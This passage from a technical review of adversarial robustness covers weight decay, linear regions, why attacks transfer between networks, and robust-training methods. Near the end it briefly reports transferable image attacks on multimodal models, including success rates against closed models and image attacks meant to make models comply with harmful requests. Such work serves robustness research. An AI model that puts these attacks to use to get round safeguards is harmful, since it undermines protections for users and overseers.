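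A low local rank does not prevent attacks. A linear classifier with one output has a Jacobian of rank 1, so no perturbation orthogonal to its weights changes its output. It is still fragile, because an attacker needs only to perturb the input along the weights.

Proposition 8 connects local complexity with the size of the weights. The gradient of a unit in layer l is at most as long as the product of the norms of the l weight matrices that lead to it. For a given total norm ‖θ‖, that product is largest when the matrices have equal norms, which makes it (‖θ‖/√l)^l. Unless the weights are very small, summing over all L layers gives

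LC ≤ K′ · ‖θ‖^L

with a new constant K′. In a four-layer network, halving the weight norm therefore cuts the bound to a sixteenth. Patel and Montúfar state the proposition for the smallest weight norm that could compute the same function. That version does not follow, because their local complexity depends on the weights a network actually has. Weight decay acts on the actual weights, so the argument about decay needs only the weaker version.

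Corollary 10 adds the assumption that, late in training, the weight norm ‖θ‖ grows like (log 1/λ)^(1/L), where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The bound on local complexity then becomes proportional to log(1/λ), so raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve the bound. The assumption comes from a theorem about smooth networks, so it is a heuristic for ReLU networks. In experiments, networks with more weight decay tended to finish training with lower local complexity, and a linear fit in log(1/λ) accounted for 70% of the variation.

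Part of this fall may not reflect any change in where the region boundaries are, because this measure of local complexity also drops when weights and thresholds simply shrink. The count that Humayun and colleagues use does not drop in that case, so it would be a better test of whether weight decay moves the boundaries.

### Fewer dimensions and more predictable attacks

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers without a bottleneck on CIFAR-10, varying the weight decay. They defined the effective dimension of the 384-dimensional representation as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of its variance. As in their bottleneck experiments, they also measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the classes not involved in it.

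| Weight decay | Effective dimension | Correlation of predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

They conclude that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities. But the correlation depends only on the pattern of a successful attack, not on its length, so a network could have a correlation of 1 and a decision boundary far from every image. In the bottleneck experiments, the same correlation fell steeply while accuracy under PGD hardly rose. A similar change in the weight decay experiment is therefore weak evidence of a change in robustness.

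A shortage of dimensions also explains less of the table than it seems to. Three class directions fit in a plane 120° apart, and the difference between any two is at right angles to the third, so an attack that moves the representation straight from one class towards another leaves the third score unchanged. Ten classes fit in nine dimensions in the same way, with a cosine of −1/9 between every pair. The networks with a ten-dimensional bottleneck had an average overlap of 0.12, which is close to this arrangement.

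Interference between the ten classes therefore becomes unavoidable only below nine dimensions, yet most of the rise in the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.68, came before that point. Weight decay may have changed how the network arranged its class directions, or how directly pixel changes could move the representation along those directions. Either change could occur even when the representation has enough dimensions to avoid interference.

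### Different meanings of dimension

The two papers use similar words for different quantities, and a third group uses "effective dimensionality" for something else again.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Local rank | directions in which a layer responds to small changes in one image |
| Effective dimension of a representation | directions in which the representation varies across all images |
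| Rank of the last layer | independent directions that the class scores depend on |
| Effective dimensionality of a model | directions in weight space along which the loss curves noticeably |

None of these is the dimension of a perceptual manifold, which is a property of a set of inputs.

Local rank and the effective dimension of a representation can differ widely. Suppose a network trained on ten classes maps every image in a class to the same point. Its local rank is zero because small changes to an image don't change its representation, but the ten points can still span nine dimensions and avoid interference. Such a network would satisfy both accounts. Conversely, the toy networks in which Stevinson and colleagues showed that overlap causes fragility are linear, so they have no region boundaries and a local complexity of zero.

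The networks differ too. Patel and Montúfar's theorems concern fully connected networks without normalisation, in which smaller weights limit how steep the function can be. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that layer normalisation separates the size of the weights from the scale of the function, so the same weight decay could affect the two kinds of network differently. So far, the papers do not contradict each other, because low local complexity and strong interference can occur together.

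Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, did compare a kind of dimension with accuracy under attack. They took the Hessian of the loss, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and computed

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z)

where the λᵢ are now the Hessian's eigenvalues and z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. Across several families of image classifiers, models with lower N generally kept a larger share of their accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on CIFAR were exceptions.

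Adversarial training also lowered N. Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to withstand harmful changes to its weights, lowered N by 19% to 24% on average compared with the baseline. Extra training data brought the reduction to about 30%. Some of this reduction follows from the method itself, because training against weight changes directly flattens the loss in weight space. Khachaturov and Mullins make no causal claim, and a low N does not show whether features overlap or whether many region boundaries lie near an image.

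### Networks under attack

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that weight decay was preferable to adversarial training because it remained stable over a wider range of conditions and reduced all the generalisation errors they considered. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's finding that stronger regularisation keeps a linear boundary from tilting. But the 2018 paper predates AutoAttack, and the best robust networks since then have all come from adversarial training.

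The experiments of Humayun and colleagues suggest the opposite. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness in fully connected networks trained on MNIST. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, some amounts of decay made region migration happen earlier and others made it happen later, though this result concerns the boundaries and not accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 result is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix says instead that more decay delays or removes the final fall in local complexity, and both passages cite a figure whose caption describes a network trained on MNIST.

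According to the same appendix, strong decay lowered the peak of local complexity. So decay can reduce the crowding of region boundaries, as Patel and Montúfar would expect, without making a network robust sooner. Gradient masking would explain the delay on MNIST at least as well. Large class scores can make PGD fail, and decay limits how large they grow, so a network with more decay should take longer to look robust.

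Truong and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, rescaling the weights after every step to hold their norm fixed. The networks generalised at every norm tested in the main range, but the time they took grew exponentially with the norm. Because the experiment set the norm directly, it is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. Weight decay lowers the norm, so it should make grokking happen sooner on modular addition, whereas on MNIST it delayed robustness. The tasks are very different, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that delayed robustness and delayed generalisation are the same process.

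Researchers have measured the effect of weight decay on robust accuracy more directly within adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) varied the decay from zero to 0.005. The best value was 0.0005, and removing decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found the same best value for a different architecture. Accuracy under PGD was 48.28% at a decay of 0.0003, 54.14% at 0.0005 and 49.69% at 0.0007, while clean accuracy stayed between 82.5% and 85.4%.

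An intermediate weight decay works best, which fits neither the prediction that more decay helps nor the prediction that it hurts. Overfitting, which is common in adversarial training, explains this more easily. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that more decay reduced the weight norm and improved generalisation but made the training set harder to fit, until training failed completely at a decay of 0.01. Even so, adversarially trained networks had larger weight norms than ordinary ones. The paper suggests that a network needs large weights to fit adversarial examples. If so, small weights cannot explain why these networks are robust.

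Stevinson et al. report that Savostianova et al. (2023) and Barsbey et al. (2026) linked low-rank weight matrices to adversarial vulnerability and attributed it to exploding singular values and poor conditioning. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches inputs along different directions, and the matrix is poorly conditioned when the largest is many times the smallest. On this view, low-rank networks are vulnerable when they compensate for having few directions by amplifying them strongly. Weight decay lowers the rank but also penalises large singular values, so the fragility of low-rank networks does not show that weight decay makes networks fragile.

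### An experiment that could decide

To test the two accounts against each other, researchers would have to train the same architecture at many strengths of weight decay, with several random seeds for each. They would need to measure local complexity (by both the count and the density), the overlap between class directions, and accuracy under AutoAttack on every network. Accuracy should rise as local complexity falls if region boundaries control robustness, and fall as overlap grows if interference controls it.

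AutoAttack at 8/255 would probably reduce the accuracy of every ordinarily trained network to almost zero, which would hide any difference between them. The test therefore also needs much smaller perturbation limits, or the median distance to the decision boundary over images that all the networks classify correctly. Using only those images would also avoid counting a loss of clean accuracy at high weight decay as a loss of robustness.

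Weight decay changes many things at once, so the comparison would still need controls. One control is to fix the last layer before training, with the ten class directions evenly spread, so that decay cannot change the overlap between classes. If robustness still responded to decay in the same way, that overlap could not be the reason, although features in earlier layers might still interfere. A second control, for networks without normalisation, is to hold the weight norm constant, as Truong and colleagues did, and check whether robustness still changes when the region boundaries move.

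## Why attacks transfer between models

An attack computed on one network (the source) often fools a separately trained network (the target), sometimes one with a different architecture. Researchers call this transfer. An input's distance to the decision boundary in a single network doesn't predict transfer, because an attack on the source reaches the target's boundary only if the two networks are vulnerable in similar directions.

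For linear classifiers with two classes, the condition is exact. Suppose the target's boundary is a distance d from an image, the attack has length ε, and θ is the angle between the shortest paths to the two networks' boundaries. The attack fools the target when

ε · cos θ > d

If two networks' weaknesses were unrelated, an attack built for one would work no better on the other than random noise, which must be about √n times as long as the best attack to succeed in n dimensions. Explaining transfer therefore requires explaining why separately trained networks are vulnerable in the same directions. Region boundaries don't obviously explain this, because local complexity measures only how densely the boundaries are packed, so two networks could have equally dense boundaries and share no attacks.

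### The gap between two decision boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. Starting from a test image, they moved along a straight line until the source model's predicted class changed, did the same for the target model along the same line, and took the difference between the two distances. The line led towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input that the source model assigned to another class.

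For fully connected networks on MNIST, the source's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the source's and target's boundaries was only 0.32. If both boundaries were flat and equally far from the image, this gap would correspond to an angle of about 33° between them. If their orientations were unrelated, the target's boundary would have been about 46 away along the same line. For most pairs of models, including pairs of different types, the gap was smaller than the distance to the boundary in all three kinds of direction. When the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop an attack of length 5.

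Tramèr and colleagues counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another could each fool the source model. For a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 perturbations of length 5 or less, of which 24.87 also fooled the target model. A random perturbation of length 5 from the space these spanned fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. When both models were convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 perturbations fooled the source and 2.24 of them also fooled the target.

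This space is large partly because the limit on perturbation size is generous. For a linear function, the number of orthogonal perturbations of length ε that reach a boundary at distance d is (ε/d)², rounded down. With ε = 5, a distance of 1 gives 25 directions and a distance of 0.5 gives 100. The share of directions that transfers is more informative than the number. It was 56% for the fully connected pair but only 15% for the convolutional pair.

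These measurements describe transfer precisely but don't explain it, because a small gap along the line of attack is almost the same thing as transfer, just as a short boundary distance is almost the same thing as vulnerability.

### Patterns that both networks learn

Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer because fragile patterns belong to the data, so networks trained on similar data learn many of the same ones. They tested this with the relabelled dataset, in which a network can learn the true classes only from the perturbations. They generated the perturbations with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on the dataset. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean test images after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's attacks after ordinary training.

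This is a correlation across five architectures, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might learn the same quirks more easily whether or not they reflect the data. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations add support because they taught a new network almost nothing about the true classes. Crawford and colleagues counted an attack as using a data pattern if it transferred between copies of a network, so their percentages can't add further support.

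Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They computed a perturbation without using any network, by taking the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST. Adding it to images or subtracting it from them, at an L2 length of 4, reduced the accuracy of every type of model they tried.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
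| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The direction comes entirely from the data, so models can share a weakness even if they are built in completely different ways. But the shift leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some images, so the pattern is partly visible to people.

They also stopped transfer by changing the data. On the original digits, one-step attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They altered two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this relation, but the quadratic model learned to rely on it. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's attacks worked on the other. Two vulnerable models trained on the same images therefore need not share attacks if they learn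 different patterns.

### Matching arrangements of features

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to similar patterns of interference. They returned to their artificial task, in which networks store seven classes in two dimensions, and varied which inputs tended to be active together. For each version of the data, they trained 45 pairs of networks from different random seeds, compared the arrangement of feature directions within each pair, and tested attacks made for one network on the other.

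| Inputs | Arrangement across seeds | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | varies freely | 5% |
| Coupled in pairs of classes | partly fixed | 33% |
| Classes with neighbouring numbers often active together | nearly identical | 98% |

One proposed explanation for the pattern is interference avoidance, in which training arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere less with one another. When inputs are independent, training doesn't favor any particular order of the classes. Seven evenly spaced directions can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and reflections, so two networks would rarely arrive at the same order by chance.

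The earlier example with three inputs in two dimensions shows why a mismatch in how two networks store their inputs stops an attack from transferring. The source network stores the inputs along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), so its attack from class 1 to class 2 runs along (−1, 1, 1.4). If the target network instead stores the third input along (0.8, −0.6), its own attack runs along (−1, 1, −1.4). In both networks, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is 0.50 away from the input (1, 0, 0). But the perturbation that reduces the source's score gap from 1 to 0 reduces the target's only from 1 to 0.99, because in the target the effect of changing the third input almost cancels the effect of changing the other two.

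Stevinson and colleagues also prove that rotating the whole arrangement makes no difference. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and apply it to both the encoder W_e and the class directions w_c. The best attack from class j to class k then stays the same:

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The same cancellation leaves every class score unchanged for every input, so the two networks compute the same function. They would share all their attacks, whatever made them vulnerable to them. The proof shows which differences between networks don't affect their attacks, but it doesn't show that interference causes transfer.

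*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to any invertible matrix Q. If one network has the representation φ(x) and the readout w, another can have Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw and still compute the same function. This time the angles between features can change. In the source network above, doubling the second coordinate of the representation and halving that of every class direction changes the cosine between the directions of classes 1 and 3 from −0.6 to −0.83, but every attack stays the same. Transfer depends on how strongly each input affects each score, which depends on both the encoder and the readout, so the overlap between class directions doesn't determine transfer by itself.

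If a random rotation relates two networks' hidden representations, which have H dimensions, a perturbation added to the source's hidden layer has on average about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the target as on the source, or 3.5% for H = 512. Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of CIFAR-10 images worked about as well on new networks as on the source, or slightly less well, while perturbations of hidden layers worked much less well there. The image perturbations were well above the usual limit of 8/255, but the result shows that networks can be vulnerable to the same input perturbations even when their internal coordinates differ.

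### Separate causes or one chain

The three explanations may describe successive steps of one process, in which patterns in the data shape how features are arranged, and that arrangement determines where the decision boundary lies. Stevinson and colleagues found evidence for the first step in their vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across random seeds, which they attribute to visual features that the classes share. However, they measured transfer only in the artificial task. Gorton and Lewis also list transfer among the effects that superposition could explain, but their experiments did not test it.

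A high transfer rate between ordinary image classifiers is therefore consistent with all three explanations, and only cases where they predict different results can distinguish them. In one such case, the artificial task with independent inputs, networks trained on the same kind of data all reached over 95% accuracy, but attacks rarely transferred because the arrangements differed. A shared task is therefore not enough to make attacks transfer reliably. But the task contained no fragile patterns for the networks to share, so the result may not apply to photographs.

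To run a comparable test on photographs, researchers would train several networks on the same images through a narrow bottleneck, with the class directions fixed in a different order in each. The networks would need similar accuracy and similar boundary distances, because a network with a closer boundary is easier to fool whatever the direction of the attack. Shared data patterns would be the better explanation if attacks still transferred well, while the arrangement of class directions would matter more if transfer fell sharply. Researchers could also run the reverse test, giving all the networks the same class directions but training them on images with different predictive patterns, much like the two altered pixels in the digits.

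### How strong transfer is now

Published transfer rates vary enormously depending on how transfer is tested. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that many studies use an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. A perturbation of that size can damage an image enough that many networks misclassify it even if they share no weakness. When they used a limit of 4/255 and required a specific wrong class, most attacks transferred almost 0% of the time.

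In the most controlled recent comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of deepfakes, which are faces that AI has generated or altered. The detectors covered every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The researchers attacked 2,000 images on each detector, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and tested the results on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack. The other optimised each perturbation to keep working after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks almost always fooled the detector they were made on, but AutoAttack fooled the other detectors only 7.21% of the time on average, compared with 19.52% for the second attack.

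The table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer rate was when source and target shared a property, with their other properties matched.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Attack that withstands image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These results favour the account based on data patterns, at least for the attack that transfers better. Crawford and colleagues had found that adversarial examples that use data features usually survive crops, rotations and similar changes, while those that exploit bugs do not. An attack built to survive such changes should rely more on data patterns, and its transfer did depend most on shared pretraining and training data. AutoAttack depended on the exact architecture, which suggests that it exploits weaknesses in the network's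 design. Similar arrangements of features could also partly explain the transfer, but Mamede and colleagues did not measure the detectors' representations. They also trained each combination only once, so they could not estimate how much transfer varies between random seeds.

A target can be vulnerable even when attacks transfer poorly on average. For each image, Mamede and colleagues also checked whether any attack made using a pool of other detectors succeeded against the target. They excluded detectors that had the target's architecture or whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images. The success rate was 64.48%. This is an upper limit for an attacker who cannot query the target, because it counts an image as a success if any of 60 or 80 attempts works.

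Attacks transfer especially often between adversarially trained networks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested transfer between ImageNet networks with a perturbation size of 16/255. Adversarially trained targets had 48.09% accuracy under attacks made on ordinary networks and 13.16% under attacks made on other adversarially trained networks. The targets were the same in both cases, so their clean accuracy cannot explain the difference. Wang and colleagues found that attacks could transfer poorly between a robust and a non-robust network of the same architecture, and better between robust networks of different architectures.

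Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features. This naturally extends the data-pattern account, because an attack on a robust network has to change patterns that other robust networks also use. The interference account has more difficulty explaining this transfer. If adversarial training reduces interference, as it did in the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, an attack should have less of it to exploit in both networks. The remaining interference could still be more alike across networks, but the study did not test this.

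Attacks also transfer to large models that take both images and text. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), existing attacks computed on ALBEF, a small image–text model, succeeded 50% to 67% of the time on two Qwen2.5-VL models and 90% to 91% of the time on a LLaVA model. These attacks changed both the image and the text, and the only task was to classify whether the two matched.

Reported success rates against closed models depend heavily on how success is measured. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that targeted image attacks succeeded 69.20% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, and its best attack succeeded only 3.3% to 15.0% of the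 time on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including 12.1% on Claude Opus 4.6 in its standard mode. The closed models probably share much of their training data with the public models that attackers use, but they may also share design choices, so these rates don't isolate the cause of transfer.

Image attacks meant to make a model comply with harmful requests have transferred much less well. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image affects the language part of such a model like a perturbation of its internal activations, and that these perturbations transfer only between models with aligned representations. They report that image attacks did transfer between models whose representations were similar enough. But the attacks on Claude also used images, so the type of input cannot fully explain the difference. Attacks that change what a model recognises in a picture may rely on patterns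 common to many training sets, while attacks that steer its language may depend more on how that model connects images to words.

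## Training methods that each explanation suggests

Each explanation of adversarial examples suggests a way to train more robust networks. If the explanation is right, the method should raise robust accuracy, ideally for a reason unique to that explanation. The papers use different networks, perturbation limits and attacks, so each method is best compared with the adversarially trained network in the same paper. Many of the geometric methods date from 2018 and 2019, before AutoAttack existed, but Croce and Hein later ran it on several of the published networks.

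### Enlarging linear regions

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, tested the region account most directly. Their method pushes region boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training images, and it gives a guarantee for each image x:

1. Inside the linear region around x, the input to every hidden unit j is a linear function, v_j·x + a_j. The unit switches where this function is zero, at a distance of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖ from x.
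2. The smallest of these distances over all units is the distance to the edge of the region, d_B.
3. The class scores are also linear inside the region, so the same kind of formula gives the distance at which each rival class would catch up with the predicted one. The smallest of these is d_D.
4. A perturbation shorter than d_B cannot leave the region, so up to that length the network is a linear classifier. If d_D is at most d_B, then d_D is the exact boundary distance. Otherwise, no perturbation shorter than d_B can change the class.

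The two-unit network introduced earlier shows both outcomes. The point (0.45, 0.5) is 0.035 from the decision boundary and 0.45 from the edge of its region, so the method gives the exact distance. The point (0.1, 0.2) is 0.1 from the edge of its region, so the method guarantees only 0.1, even though the decision boundary is 0.49 away.

The training loss adds a penalty for falling short of two target distances, γ_B and γ_D:

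cross-entropy + λ · [ max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D) ]

For a misclassified image, d_D counts as negative, so the penalty also pushes the image towards the correct side. The table shows results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 2/255. The last column gives the share of images for which a verification method proved that no attack within the limit can succeed.

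| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Region and boundary penalty | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter's provable method | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

The penalty made the network far more robust than ordinary training did, and no later attack, including AutoAttack, can push accuracy on these images below the guaranteed figure. But the penalty alone gave lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training did, and it reduced clean accuracy more. Wong and Kolter's method, which minimises a provable upper bound on the loss under attack, gave better guarantees than either version of the penalty.

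The loss contains a term for region size and another for boundary distance, so these results do not show which one helped. Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the boundary term. In all six comparisons, adding the region term raised the average guaranteed distance, for example from 0.13 to 0.68 on clothing images. The average length of the perturbations that an attack found rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one.

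The region term made a ten-layer network more robust on German traffic signs. The guaranteed distance with the term was 0.64, while an attack on the network without it needed a distance of only 0.48 on average. In the other comparisons, the gap between the guarantees and the attacks is too wide to tell whether the true distance grew.

Larger regions make robustness easier to prove, which is their clearest benefit. An exact solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images and verified 1% of them for an ordinary network. For the penalised networks, it took 35 to 79 minutes and verified at least 99.3%. The solver has fewer cases to check in these networks because fewer units can switch within the attack limit.

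The guarantee from a single region works poorly in larger networks. In the convolutional networks, it gave the exact boundary distance for fewer than one test image in a thousand. Large regions do not seem necessary for robustness, since the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured left their linear regime within one gray level. The region account also suggests removing batch normalisation, but only PGD results support this on CIFAR-10.

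### Increasing the boundary distance

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, tried to increase boundary distance directly. Their objective is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · Σ cross-entropy

where d(x) is the boundary distance, the first sum runs over correctly classified images and the second over misclassified ones. Once an image is d_max from the boundary, it no longer contributes.

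There is no formula for d(x) in a deep network, but Ding and colleagues proved that training can increase it indirectly. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that changes the class. At x + δ*, the correct class and another class have equal scores. After a small training step that favours the correct class at that point, δ* no longer changes the class. Every shorter perturbation had failed before the step, so the shortest successful one must now be longer. In practice, the method approximates δ* using PGD and a search along the attack direction, then trains on both the clean image and x + δ*.

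The same reasoning explains when ordinary adversarial training should work. If the boundary is farther from the image than the training limit ε, each step pushes outwards a loss contour that lies between the image and the boundary, which raises a lower bound on the distance between them. If the boundary is closer than ε, the contour being pushed lies beyond the boundary, and the boundary itself can move inwards. Ding and colleagues therefore expected adversarial training to fail with a large ε, and to work better if ε started small and increased.

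Both expectations held on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under 320 PGD attacks per image, some made against the network itself and others transferred from different networks. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
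| Adversarial, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Adversarial, ε growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| Boundary distance, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

This is one of the few cases in which an account correctly predicted both a failure of training and a way to fix it. But the method's accuracy at the standard limit of 8/255 was disappointing, less than a percentage point above adversarial training and well below TRADES. AutoAttack later reduced its measured robust accuracy from 47.18% to 41.44%.

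Training on boundary distance spread robustness more evenly than adversarial training. In an experiment with L2 perturbations, 37.8% of training images were still within 0.05 of the boundary after adversarial training, compared with 20.4% after training on boundary distance. Adversarial training had increased the distance mainly for images that were already easy.

### Straightening the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss. To find out whether this was a cause of robustness or a side effect, they trained networks to have low curvature without showing them attacked images. Their loss is

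ℓ(x) + γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, z is a unit vector along the signs of its gradient, and h is a small step. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same along that step.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, a wide ResNet kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% after adversarial training. Its accuracy was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack, so gradient masking did not explain most of the result. AutoAttack later reduced its accuracy to 38.50%, which means the gain over ordinary training was real but smaller than it first appeared.

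Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured nonlinearity over the whole range open to an attacker. Their measure is the largest gap between the actual loss and the prediction from the gradient:

γ(x) = max over allowed δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

An attack that adds a perturbation δ to the input x can change the loss ℓ by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(x). The first term is the size of the change that a linear approximation of the loss predicts, and γ(x) is the largest error of that approximation over the allowed perturbations. Training adds both terms to the loss, with separate weights, and evaluates them at the perturbation where the error is largest.

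Qin and colleagues started by observing that weak adversarial training makes the loss nonlinear. CIFAR-10 networks trained against one or two PGD steps had a γ, the measure of this nonlinearity, of around 10 and zero accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy rose to about 46%. A network trained with two-step searches on γ alone kept 44.50% accuracy, so penalising nonlinearity prevented the failure.

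Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 52.81% accuracy under an attack that tries every wrong class in turn, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 50.53% for TRADES. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the method reached 47.0% against 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The CIFAR-10 network kept 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, which lowered most other accuracies reported in the period.

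### Straight or merely flat?

The success of these penalties seems to support the idea that robustness comes from a longer linear regime. But cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the class scores, so a network can keep the loss nearly straight across the attack range by making its scores change very little. Qin and colleagues derived a bound that shows this:

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ(x) + e) )

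Here p is the probability of the true class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If p is 0.8, γ is 0.02 and e is negligible, the slope can change the loss by at most about 0.22 within the limit. A penalty on nonlinearity therefore also lowers the slope. Their networks also used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, so they had no exactly linear regions to enlarge.

Srinivas and colleagues separate slope from curvature best. They also attacked their CIFAR-100 networks with PGD at an L2 limit of 0.2. The table shows the results alongside gradient length and normalised curvature (curvature relative to gradient length). The gradient-difference penalty comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

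| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 16.2% |
| Penalty on normalised curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Gradient-difference penalty | 8.9 | 116 | 39.0% |
| Penalties on normalised curvature and gradient length | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
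| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

The three networks with long gradients kept 16% to 18% accuracy, even though two of them had low curvature. The four with short gradients kept 38% to 45%. The gradient-difference penalty shortened the gradient exactly as much as a direct penalty on its length and gave almost the same robustness, so it probably worked mainly by shortening the gradient. Penalising both gradient length and curvature gave another 4.6 points over penalising length alone, so curvature still mattered once the gradient was short.

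These results come from PGD attacks with a small perturbation limit, and PGD can fail to find adversarial examples when gradients are small. Convincing evidence for the slope explanation would require testing with AutoAttack.

### Lowering the slope directly

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, supplied that test. They trained only on natural images and minimised

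0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and σ is the constant by which the network divides pixel values. If the loss were linear, the worst L-infinity perturbation of size ε would raise it by exactly ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The penalty is therefore a one-term approximation to adversarial training that requires no search for an attack.

They applied the penalty to Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The robust accuracies are from AutoAttack.

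| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% of the computing time per batch. A slightly heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The gap in robust accuracy between the penalty and adversarial training widens as the perturbation limit increases, as one would expect, because the penalty controls the slope only at the image.

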